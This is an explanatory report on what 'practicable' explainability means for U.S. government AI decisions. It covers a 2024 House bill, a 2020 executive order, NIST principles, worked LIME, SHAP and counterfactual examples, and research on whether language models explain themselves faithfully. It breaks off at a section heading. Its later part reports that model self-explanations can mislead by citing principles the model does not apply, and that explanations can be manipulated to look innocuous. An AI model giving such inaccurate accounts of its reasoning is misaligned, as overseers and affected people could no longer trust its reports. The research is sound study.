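# What "practicable" explainability requires of government AI decisions, and who the explanation is for

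## What does it mean for a government AI decision to be explainable?

An AI system's explainability is how far an agency or developer can give people a true and usable account of why the system produced an output. The question arises in government because public agencies use AI to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, which tax returns to audit and which reports of child neglect to follow up first. Laws and policies on government AI often call for explanations, but often only as far as is practicable.

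The *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (H.R. 7532), a U.S. House bill, contains one of the fuller versions of that standard. It would require the purpose, operations, risks and outcomes of federal AI applications to be "sufficiently explainable and understandable, to the extent practicable" to "subject matter experts, users, impacted parties, and others, as appropriate". James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, introduced the bill in March 2024 with cosponsors as politically far apart as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Clay Higgins. His committee approved it 36 to 3 and reported it to the full House on December 18, 2024.

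### The clause and its ancestor

The wording derives from the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), in which President Donald Trump set nine principles for the use of AI by civilian federal agencies. The bill's nine purposes match those principles one for one, in the same sequence, and the fifth item on each list deals with understanding. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's report, also titled *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), lists the executive order among the earlier efforts the committee meant to build on.

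| | White House order, 2020 | U.S. House of Representatives bill, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the duty | "Agencies shall ensure" | One of the purposes of a new subchapter of federal law |
| What people should understand | Operations and outcomes | Purpose, operations, risks and outcomes |
| Standard | "sufficiently understandable" | "sufficiently explainable and understandable" |
| Limit | None | "to the extent practicable" |
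| Audience | Subject-matter experts, users and others | Subject-matter experts, users, impacted parties and others |
| Closing words | "as appropriate" | "as appropriate" |

Affected persons, meaning the people whose benefit, status, liberty or money a decision concerns, gain most from the change. The order's sentence covers someone who loses a benefit only if the agency counts that person among the "others", whereas the bill names affected persons explicitly. The bill also widens what an agency has to make clear to include the system's purpose and risks. An agency can explain these before it uses the system to decide any case, so a failure to do so would be hard to blame on the mathematics.

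The addition of "explainable" is harder to interpret. "Understandable" means that the listener can understand the decision, while "explainable" suggests that somebody must be able to give an account of it. The drafters may have intended that difference, or they may have simply used two words for the same idea. The definitions section of the new subchapter lists seven terms, including "national security system", but not "explainable".

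The practicability qualifier came from elsewhere in the order, where it applies to keeping records of an AI application's inputs and outputs and to disclosing information about its use, but not to understanding. The bill's drafters kept the qualifier for disclosure, removed it from record-keeping and added it to explanation. A possible reason is that an agency can nearly always record a system's inputs and outputs but cannot always explain how the system got from one to the other. The committee did not give this reason, and its section-by-section analysis does not comment on the phrase.

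Both texts leave "sufficiently" and "as appropriate" undefined, and neither specifies what purpose an explanation must be sufficient for. An explanation that lets a caseworker spot a wrong input may not be detailed enough for an auditor checking whether the system treats two groups alike. "As appropriate" is also grammatically ambiguous. It may let an agency decide only who the "others" are, or it may let the agency decide which of the listed audiences count for a given system. In the bill, "sufficiently" sets a minimum, but "to the extent practicable" appears to excuse an agency that cannot meet it.

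### What legal force the two texts have

The House never voted on H.R. 7532, and the bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025. Its official history on govinfo (2024), the government's publications site, ends on the day of the committee's report, when the bill went onto the Union Calendar, the list of measures waiting for the House floor. AGORA's *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct. AGORA's copy also shows that the explainability clause had the same wording when Comer introduced the bill.

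The bill does not appear to have been reintroduced. The closest measure in the next Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a broad package that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April 2026. One of its titles covers federal AI governance, including standards and agency AI officers, but no section heading mentions explainability. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI.

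Had the bill passed, it would have required the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets policy for agencies, to oversee federal AI in order to implement the bill's purposes. It would also have required agency heads to comply with related "policies, purposes, standards, and guidelines". The committee described the purposes as nine directives for agency heads. Separate provisions covered notices, appeals, public charters for AI systems and outside evaluation.

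Trump's 2020 executive order, by contrast, is still in use. He revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI at the start of his second term, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* recounts, but left his own in place. An April 2025 memorandum on federal AI use from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists the 2020 order among the laws and policies that its requirements are consistent with. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also cites it as one of three authorities that require agencies to report their uses of AI.

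The order's final section disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so a person who receives an unintelligible decision cannot sue under the order for a clearer one. The executive branch enforces the order itself. Each agency must check its AI systems against the principles, draw up a plan within 120 days to fix or retire those that fall short, and then "strive" to carry out the plan within 180 days, subject to existing resources. The order also exempts defense and national security systems and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Because both texts concern federal agencies, neither sets a standard for a county child-welfare office or a city police department.

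### Who the explanation is for

The people in these lists fall into three audiences. The first is officials and subject-matter experts, who work with the output. A subject-matter expert, such as a caseworker, doctor or tax examiner, knows the field of the decision and can judge whether an output makes sense. The second is affected persons, who are subject to the decision and may want to challenge it. Contestability is their practical ability to challenge a decision and get it corrected if it is wrong. The third is oversight bodies, meaning courts, auditors, inspectors general, regulators and legislatures, which check the agency.

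Neither clause names oversight bodies, so they are covered only if they count as "others". The White House order does name Congress, but in its principle on transparency, which requires disclosure of information about the use of AI. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability also treated oversight as a matter of transparency, and argued that disclosure should serve supervision within government as well as the public.

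The term "users" is also ambiguous. The user of a fraud-scoring tool is an official, while the user of a chatbot on an agency's website is a member of the public, who may also be the person affected. The bill mostly resolves this by mentioning impacted parties separately, which covers affected people whether or not they are users.

### Four different accounts of one decision

Asking an agency to explain an AI decision can mean at least four things. Suppose a benefits agency runs a model that gives each housing claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. One claim scores 87, an official opens the file, and the payments stop.

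An account of how the model computes applies to every claim. It describes which inputs the model uses, how it combines them, and which past cases the developers trained it on. If the model is a short points table, a person can follow the calculation directly, and specialists call the model interpretable. Many models are too large for that, so an analyst may use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation, meaning one made after the fact. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the system did.

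An account of one output explains only the score of 87. It might be an attribution, which divides the score among the inputs that produced it, assigning some points to a recent change of address and others to a mismatch in reported rent. Or it might be a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the result to change. For example, the claim would have scored below the threshold for review if the two rent figures had agreed.

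A legal statement of reasons gives the facts the agency found, the rule it applied, and how they led to the decision. In the housing case, the agency might write that the claimant had a second income from March, that the regulations cap income at a certain level, and that entitlement therefore ended. The statement need not include the score. Even a perfect attribution of the score could leave the agency without a legal ground, because a recent move may predict fraud without being a legal reason to stop a benefit.

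Disclosure that an agency used AI explains the least of the four, and it is where federal practice is most developed. Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses, and the government technology news outlet FedScoop counted 2,133 entries for 2024. For the 2025 round, OMB asked agencies what problem each system should solve, what it outputs and which demographic variables it uses. For deployed systems that an agency rates as high-impact, OMB also asked about testing, independent review and whether an affected individual can appeal. It did not ask whether that individual receives an explanation. The closest question is whether the agency trains operators to interpret the output, which concerns officials. A claimant who found the housing model in such an inventory would learn that it exists but nothing about the 87.

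These accounts differ most clearly when a decision is AI-assisted, meaning that an official signs it after a system has informed or recommended it. In a solely automated decision, the output is the decision, so explaining the output explains much of the decision. When an official makes the decision, an explanation of the system's score doesn't cover how the official interpreted it, and the official's written reasons may omit the score.

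Bills differ on when an AI system counts as assisting a decision. H.R. 7532 covered decisions based solely on an AI output and also those that AI had "substantively and meaningfully informed, augmented, or assisted". The *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026*, which Sara Jacobs introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, counts a system that assists if it is "capable of altering the outcome of the decision". Suppose a fraud score only sets the order in which staff open files. Under the first test, an agency could argue that the score did not substantively inform any decision. Under the second, it would have more trouble denying that the score could alter an outcome if staff never reach the files at the bottom.

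### An explanation can be clear and false

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has supplied the most useful vocabulary for judging explanations, though its principles are not binding rules. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. By process they mean the design and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and data. They then set out four principles:

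- **Explanation.** The system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality. A wrong or unreadable explanation satisfies it.
- **Meaningful.** The intended recipient understands the explanation. The same text can pass with one reader and fail with another.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works. This is the property that other researchers call faithfulness.
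- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its output. Given a photograph of an apple, a program that classifies birds should report that it found no bird.

Phillips and his coauthors distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer was right. Either can be high when the other is low. The housing model may correctly flag a claim as fraudulent while the explanation on the official's screen names inputs that hardly mattered. It may also flag a legitimate claim and produce an accurate explanation of how it reached that result, which is the explanation a claimant would most want. In 2021 researchers had standard measures for decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanation accuracy.

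Making an explanation more accurate can also make it less meaningful to its audience. A full description of the model's processing may be true but useless to a claimant, who may easily follow two plain sentences that leave out most of what happened. Phillips and colleagues compare a neuroscientist who describes the same finding to a colleague, to an undergraduate and to her parents. They accept that a simple explanation will do for some audiences, so they allow some flexibility in how to measure accuracy. That seems right, but it is still hard to judge when a simplification has become a misstatement.

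Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) describes a stricter draft of NIST's principles, which called for evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs. The final version drops "all", allows an explanation of the process in place of one for the output, and acknowledges that some AI systems may need no explanation. The second change matters a good deal to a person contesting one decision, because a description of the general process may not address their case.

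In H.R. 7532, "explainable" corresponds roughly to the Explanation principle and "understandable" to the Meaningful principle. Knowledge limits are partly covered by another of the bill's purposes, which would confine AI to the use cases for which developers trained it. But neither the bill nor the order requires the explanation of an output to be accurate. Both call for accurate use of AI, and the bill would also have required accurate charters for some systems, describing their purpose, data, testing and use. In ordinary English, "explainable" already implies accuracy, since a false account explains nothing. In practice, though, accuracy is harder for an agency to check than understandability, because someone has to compare the explanation with the model rather than ask the people who read it.

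## What can current methods show about why a scoring model gave its result?

Comparing an explanation with a model is easiest when the model is small enough to write out in full. Suppose a benefits agency scores claims for fraud with a formula that has only two inputs:

score = 10 + 30A + 10B + 40AB

A is 1 if the income on the claim differs from the income in tax records, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the claimant recently changed address, and 0 otherwise. The agency suspends payments at a score of 60 or more. One claimant has both an income mismatch and a recent move, so she scores 90 and the agency suspends her payments.

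This model distinguishes only four kinds of claimant. Someone who has not moved and has no mismatch scores 10, someone who has only moved scores 20, someone with only a mismatch scores 40, and someone with both scores 90. A model with many more inputs has too many combinations to list, so analysts use post hoc methods instead. Because the list for this model is complete, they can check each method's results against the model's actual behavior.

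### Reading an interpretable model

The formula is an interpretable model, so an official could print it as a points table: 10 points for every claim, 30 for a mismatch, 10 for a move, and 40 more for having both. This explanation is faithful because the table is the model itself, and the claimant can use it to add up her own 90 points.

The table also shows that 40 of her points come from the combination of the mismatch and the move. A mismatch alone would have given her a score of 40 and a move alone a score of 20, both well under the threshold. Nothing in the model determines how much of the 40 joint points is due to the mismatch and how much to the move. Most of the problems with the other methods arise from this.

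The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists 11 techniques as broadly interpretable, including decision trees, rule lists, and linear and logistic regression. It lists random forests and neural networks among the "black box" techniques, whose workings people cannot follow. It also warns that regressions and trees stay interpretable only if they don't have too many inputs. A person can inspect a points table with 300 rows, for example, but few people could keep all the rows in mind at once.

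### LIME fits a simple formula around one case

When a model is too large to read, an analyst can fit a small model, called a local surrogate, to its behavior near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME only needs to run inputs through the model and record the outputs, so it works on any model.

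LIME makes many variations of a case by switching off some of its features at random, and runs each one through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the results, using a limited number of inputs and giving more weight to variations that resemble the original case. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME looks for the formula g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the model f near the case, π sets how quickly a variation loses weight as it becomes less similar, and Ω penalizes complexity.

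For the suspended claim, the variations are the four kinds of claimant. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is 50A + 30B, which gives the mismatch 50 points and the move 30. This surrogate predicts a score of 80 for the claim, which the model scored at 90. If a variation loses half its weight for each feature that differs from the suspended claim, the coefficients become about 57 and 37. If LIME ignores the claimant with neither feature, they become 70 and 50. The model is the same in all three cases, so the coefficients differ only because the analyst changed what counts as a nearby case.

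Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model curves sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear formula that matches it well. They suggested estimating the fit and showing it to the user with the explanation. They also used LIME to find a flaw in a classifier that told online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who saw the explanation could guess that the classifier would do badly on other text, which was not apparent from its accuracy on the test data.

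### SHAP divides the score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), an attribution method based on a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the gap between this claimant's score and a comparison score as the payoff.

Take a claimant with neither feature, who scores 10, as the comparison, and turn her into the suspended claimant one input at a time. Adding the mismatch first raises the score from 10 to 40, and adding the move then raises it to 90, so the mismatch earns 30 points and the move 50. In the opposite order the score goes from 10 to 20 to 90, so the move earns 10 and the mismatch 70. The Shapley value of an input is its average over all the orders, which is 50 for the mismatch and 30 for the move. The general formula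 for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S take the claimant's values and the rest take their values from the comparison. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which those in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half. Thirty inputs form more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the sum.

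Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per input, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions sum exactly to the score (10 + 50 + 30 = 90). An absent input contributes zero. And if the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall. LIME, with its usual weights, doesn't guarantee all three, which is why its formula could predict 80 for a score of 90. Removing one input at a time from the finished claim also gives contributions that don't add up. The score drops by 70 without the mismatch and by 50 without the move, a total of 120, but only 80 points separate this claimant from one with neither feature. The total is too high because both drops include the 40 points that the two features add only when they occur together.

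The uniqueness proof applies only after someone has chosen the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review of these methods, stresses that the proof leaves this choice open and that the choice affects the result. Suppose the agency compares the claimant with a typical claimant who has also moved recently but has no mismatch, and who scores 20. The two differ only in the mismatch, so the mismatch gets all 70 points and the move gets none. If instead half the comparison group has moved and nobody in it has a mismatch, the mismatch gets 60 points and the move gets 15.

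Without the move, the claimant would have scored 40 and kept her payments. If she reads that the move contributed nothing, she would reasonably conclude that it made no difference. The zero is correct as a comparison with other claimants, but she probably wanted to know what stopped her payments.

### Counterfactuals find a change that would reverse the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by showing how changing some inputs, while holding the rest constant, would alter the outcome, instead of dividing up the score. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Software searches for the smallest change that alters the outcome, and the agency need not disclose how the model works.

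Removing the mismatch lowers the suspended claimant's score to 20, and removing the move lowers it to 40. Either change alone reverses the decision. Together, the two counterfactuals show her that the suspension required both features, which the Shapley values of 50 and 30 do not show.

She learns this only if she receives both counterfactuals. Each changes one input, so neither is obviously the smaller change, and an agency that sends only one must choose between them. "Your payments would have continued if you had not moved" is true, but it is little help to someone who did move. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended giving several different counterfactuals in many cases. They did not settle how to measure the distance between a real case and an imagined one.

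The methods give the following results for the same claim.

| Method | Income mismatch | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Points table | 30, plus 40 shared with the move | 10, plus 40 shared with the mismatch |
| LIME, all variations equal | 50 | 30 |
| LIME, ignoring the claimant with neither feature | 70 | 50 |
| SHAP, against a claimant with neither feature | 50 | 30 |
| SHAP, against a claimant who has also moved | 70 | 0 |
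| Removing one input at a time | 70 | 50 |
| Counterfactual | Without it, score 20 and payment continues | Without it, score 40 and payment continues |

### How often explanation methods disagree

The numbers in the table differ because the methods measure slightly different things, not because of arithmetic errors. Anyone can see this in a model this small, but an analyst working with a large model sees only the conflicting results.

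For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at U.S. technology and finance companies to find out how common such disagreement was. Almost all of them, 22, nearly always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the result up or down. Differences in the numbers mattered less to them because the methods use different scales. By that standard, the methods don't conflict if one gives the mismatch 50 and another gives it 70, but they may well conflict if one gives the move 30 and another gives it nothing.

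The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants and their risk levels under COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The researchers trained a neural network on it with seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked those inputs in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 at the level of single pixels. On the tabular data, disagreement was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger.

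In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know what to do. The team had chosen pairs with varying levels of agreement, so this study does not measure how often people encounter such conflicts.

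One response since then has been to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train neural networks so that explanation methods agree about them more, and treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust. That could spare an agency some choices between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. For the fraud score, LIME with equal weights and SHAP with a baseline claimant who has neither feature both give the two features 50 and 30 points, yet neither result shows that 40 of those points come from the combination.

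### An attribution may not predict what the model would do

Reducing an input that added 40 points to a score can raise the score further, though an official who sees the 40 points will probably assume it would lower the score. Suppose a different fraud model uses the size of the income discrepancy, and a claimant with a $500 discrepancy scores 50, while someone with none scores 10. The score might climb steadily from 10 to 50, or it might climb to 70 at $300 and then fall to 50 at $500. SHAP assigns the discrepancy 40 points in both cases, but cutting the discrepancy to $400 lowers the score in the first case and raises it in the second.

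Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the contributions add up to the gap between the score and the comparison average. In a linear one, an input that does not interact with others gets the contribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. If the model is flexible enough, then for any two rival accounts of how it responds to an input near the case, such as "rising" and "falling", two versions of the model can each fit a different account and still produce the same attribution. In the worst case, a test that relies on the attribution alone does no better than guessing, because it detects the behavior no more often than it raises a false alarm.

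The theorem requires inputs that can take a range of values, so it does not apply to the formula with two yes-or-no inputs. It also does not apply to linear models, where these attributions are accurate. Because it concerns the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, they trained 10 neural networks and examined 20 cases. They checked whether the attributions showed if the output was sensitive to an input at all, and which direction of change in the input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tables but failed in other tests, and no method did well on images. The researchers saw no way to know in advance which method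 would work without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

A dependable alternative is to run the model repeatedly with altered inputs and see how the output changes. For one question about 10 inputs, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. The fraud formula needs four runs. An agency that controls its own model can answer a specific question with little computation, such as whether a smaller discrepancy would have kept the score below 60.

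More recent theoretical work also casts doubt on methods other than attribution. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases, beyond what the result alone already shows. They proved that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and that counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. Software that generates counterfactuals often cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest one. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual shows only the model's result at one other point, and a sufficiently irregular model could give any result between that point and the original case.

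The same methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, for instance that its trees are shallow or that its output cannot change abruptly. This suggests that an agency could add evidence of how stable the model's output is for similar cases. It also means that post hoc explanations are most trustworthy for simple models, which need them least. Günther and colleagues also note that a provider who wants to mislead can manipulate many of these methods to make a model's explanations look innocuous.

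### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

Now suppose the income mismatch is a data error. The tax record belongs to another person with the same name, and the claimant reported her income correctly. Her true score is 20, and the agency should not have suspended her payments.

Every method still shows that the mismatch raised her score. The effect is between 50 and 70 points under LIME, depending on the weights, and either 50 or 70 under SHAP, depending on the comparison. The counterfactual explanation is that her payments would have continued without the mismatch. This is true, but it doesn't show that there was no mismatch, and neither does the points table. All these explanations may be faithful, because they describe how the model treated its inputs, but they don't show whether those inputs were correct. Wachter and colleagues made a similar point about counterfactuals in 2017,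 writing that they describe beliefs "which need not reflect reality".

The explanation still helps her by telling her which record to check, and if she can see that record, she may spot the mistake. But she will need the record and her proof of income to overturn the decision.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two things that people may want from an explanation. One is advice on how to get a better result next time, which assumes that the decision was correct. The other is evidence that the decision was wrong by the decision maker's own standards. They argue that popular methods provide the advice but mostly fail to provide the evidence, even when the person reading the explanation has sound intuitions about how the model should behave.

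Their argument about counterfactuals fits the fraud case well. The claimant learns that she would have kept her payments if she had not moved. If she is right that a move should make no difference, the model must be wrong about either her or an otherwise identical claimant who did not move. It may be wrong about the other claimant, in which case the agency should have suspended both. The explanation therefore proves that there is an error somewhere near her case, but not that her own result is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues proved similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a simple rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. They add that most predictive models make errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is a weak reason to reverse a decision. Their theorems do not cover standard SHAP, but SHAP does no better with the false mismatch.

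They identify other evidence that would justify a reversal, the simplest being proof that an input was wrong and that correcting it changes the result. They therefore want people to be able to see the data about them and run the model with other values. In this case the claimant would enter "no mismatch" and get a score of 20. This proof depends on the model being sound, but an agency could hardly dispute that without casting doubt on its own system. A fraud department might have a better objection, that people could use this access to learn how to avoid detection. Wachter and colleagues list the risk of gaming among the reasons why organizations resist disclosure.

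Retraining the model provides another kind of evidence. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and equally accurate models can give different results for the same person. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would lead to the claimant's suspension and 30 would not. If her data are correct and the agency has no good reason to prefer its own model, Freiesleben and colleagues estimate at least a 30% chance that a model from this process gives the wrong result in her case. An explanation of a single model could not reveal this risk. The remaining kind of evidence is information the model has no input for, such as an employer's letter showing that a one-off back payment caused a real mismatch.

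### What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

An interpretable model would not have caught the false tax record, but it would remove doubts about whether an explanation matches the model. The usual argument against interpretable models is that they predict less well. Lundberg and Lee, for instance, motivated SHAP by noting that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets.

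The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected that argument in an influential 2019 paper. She urged developers to stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead, arguing that post hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong" and that the loss of accuracy is often negligible. The research on disagreement and impossibility supports her doubts about explanations but has no bearing on her claim about accuracy, which depends on the data.

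In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested the trade-off between accuracy and explainability on two public-policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that schools could offer them help. The other was to estimate house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors could decide which homes to inspect. Black-box and interpretable models performed similarly on general measures such as the share of correct predictions. The black-box models did better only on a measure specific to the task, such as how many of the top-ranked 25% of cases the model classified correctly.

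That exception matters for government because a tax office that can inspect only a quarter of homes, or a fraud team that can open only some of its files, needs the top of the list to be accurate and may care little about the rest. So the result does not fully support Rudin's claim. Bell and colleagues also found that the people in their study could predict and interpret the black-box models at least as well as the interpretable ones, so users do not automatically understand a model just because it is open to inspection.

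Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues made a larger and more recent comparison in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024, revised April 2025). They used Danish national admissions records to predict which students would complete their degrees. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a student who graduates above one who does not, so random guessing scores 50%. Using only grades and enrollment details, their most advanced model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), scored 69.6%. Logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) both scored 68.5%, and an older kind of neural network scored 67.4%. Ranking students by grade average and study program, which is close to existing practice, scored at most 64.6%.

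The transformer outperforms logistic regression by about 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. Given 1,000 pairs of students, each with one who graduates and one who doesn't, it would rank about 11 more pairs correctly. Most of the improvement came from replacing the grade average with any statistical model. Nielsen and colleagues fairly describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and transparency, but on these data the simpler model loses little accuracy.

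Both studies used records that fit in a table, as do many benefit and tax systems. They provide little evidence about images, speech or video, where the UK regulator accepts in its guidance that the most effective methods are likely to be opaque. The regulator also tells organizations to prioritize interpretable models for data about people's circumstances and behavior. Whether agencies should have to use such models is partly a legal question, but an agency can measure any loss in performance for its own system by training a simple model and a complex one on the same records and comparing their results on the share of cases that its staff have time to examine.

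## Can a language model explain its own decision?

Comparing a simple model with a complex one in this way works for records that fit in a table, but agencies also use language models, which take free text as input. A housing agency could give one a claimant's whole file, including letters, payslips and caseworkers' notes, and ask it to summarize the file, recommend a decision or draft a refusal.

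The output is then harder to explain. The fraud formula had two inputs with fixed meanings, while a file has thousands of words whose meanings depend on context. An attribution method can assign points to each word, but a claimant would learn little from the list. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can also give different outputs, and different explanations of them, for the same input. A single run is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

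A language model also produces a fluent explanation of its output when asked. People tend to find these explanations convincing, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that a convincing explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output.

An agency could look for a faithful account of a model's decision in the explanation the model gives when asked, in the reasoning that many models write before they answer (the chain of thought), or in measurements of the model's internal activity.

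### Asking the model why

When an official asks a model why it recommended a refusal, the model generates new text. That text is faithful if it mentions the factors that affected the recommendation and leaves out those that did not. Researchers usually cannot observe these factors directly, so they change the input and see whether the recommendation changes.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a story about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. When asked for Jordan's motive, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" to the story changes the answer to wanting to take credit. Since nothing else in the story changed, the word must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

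Over many cases, researchers can measure the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose the housing agency adds a caseworker's remark that the claimant "seemed evasive" to 200 files, and the recommendation changes in 40 of them. The explanations mention the remark in 30 of those 40 files, and in 20 of the 160 where the recommendation stayed the same. The correlation is:

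φ = (30 × 140 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 160 × 50 × 150) ≈ 0.58

The disclosure rate, a simpler measure, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. But a model that mentioned the remark in every explanation would have a disclosure rate of 100%, even though its explanations would not show when the remark mattered and its correlation would count as zero.

Cheah and colleagues found correlations near zero in two small open models. They then rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion only when it had changed the answer, which raised the correlation to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but weakly or not at all to a different type of insertion. In a separate experiment, they trained the models to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still mostly failed to mention those insertions.

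Researchers have reached different conclusions about how far to trust such explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task, and concluded that people could not generally trust them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted each model's answer to the second case, both with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

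gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of a model's answers correctly without its explanation and 80% with it, the gain is one third, because their errors fall from 30% to 20%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. Their own explanations also helped observers more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

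However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A refusal letter could mislead in the same way by citing a neutral rule, such as a filing deadline, that the model does not apply to otherwise similar claimants. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues did not find that misleading explanations mainly concealed social bias.

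Refusals often state that something is missing, such as proof of income, and an agency can check such a reason by supplying the missing item. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models that chose among short encyclopedia-style profiles. After a model rejected a profile for lacking a fact, such as a date of death, he added a sentence supplying one and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The effect was not statistically significant in three other models, or in the original three when they had six options instead of four. In about 32% of rejections that named a specific defect, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact, an error that an official can catch by checking the file.

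*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test that changes the explanation instead of the input. The model edits its explanation to support a different answer, and researchers give it the edited version with the original question. They count the original explanation as faithful if the answer changes to match the edit. This seems a weaker test, because a model that follows any explanation it receives would pass, even if its first explanation had nothing to do with its first answer.

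### Reasoning written before the answer

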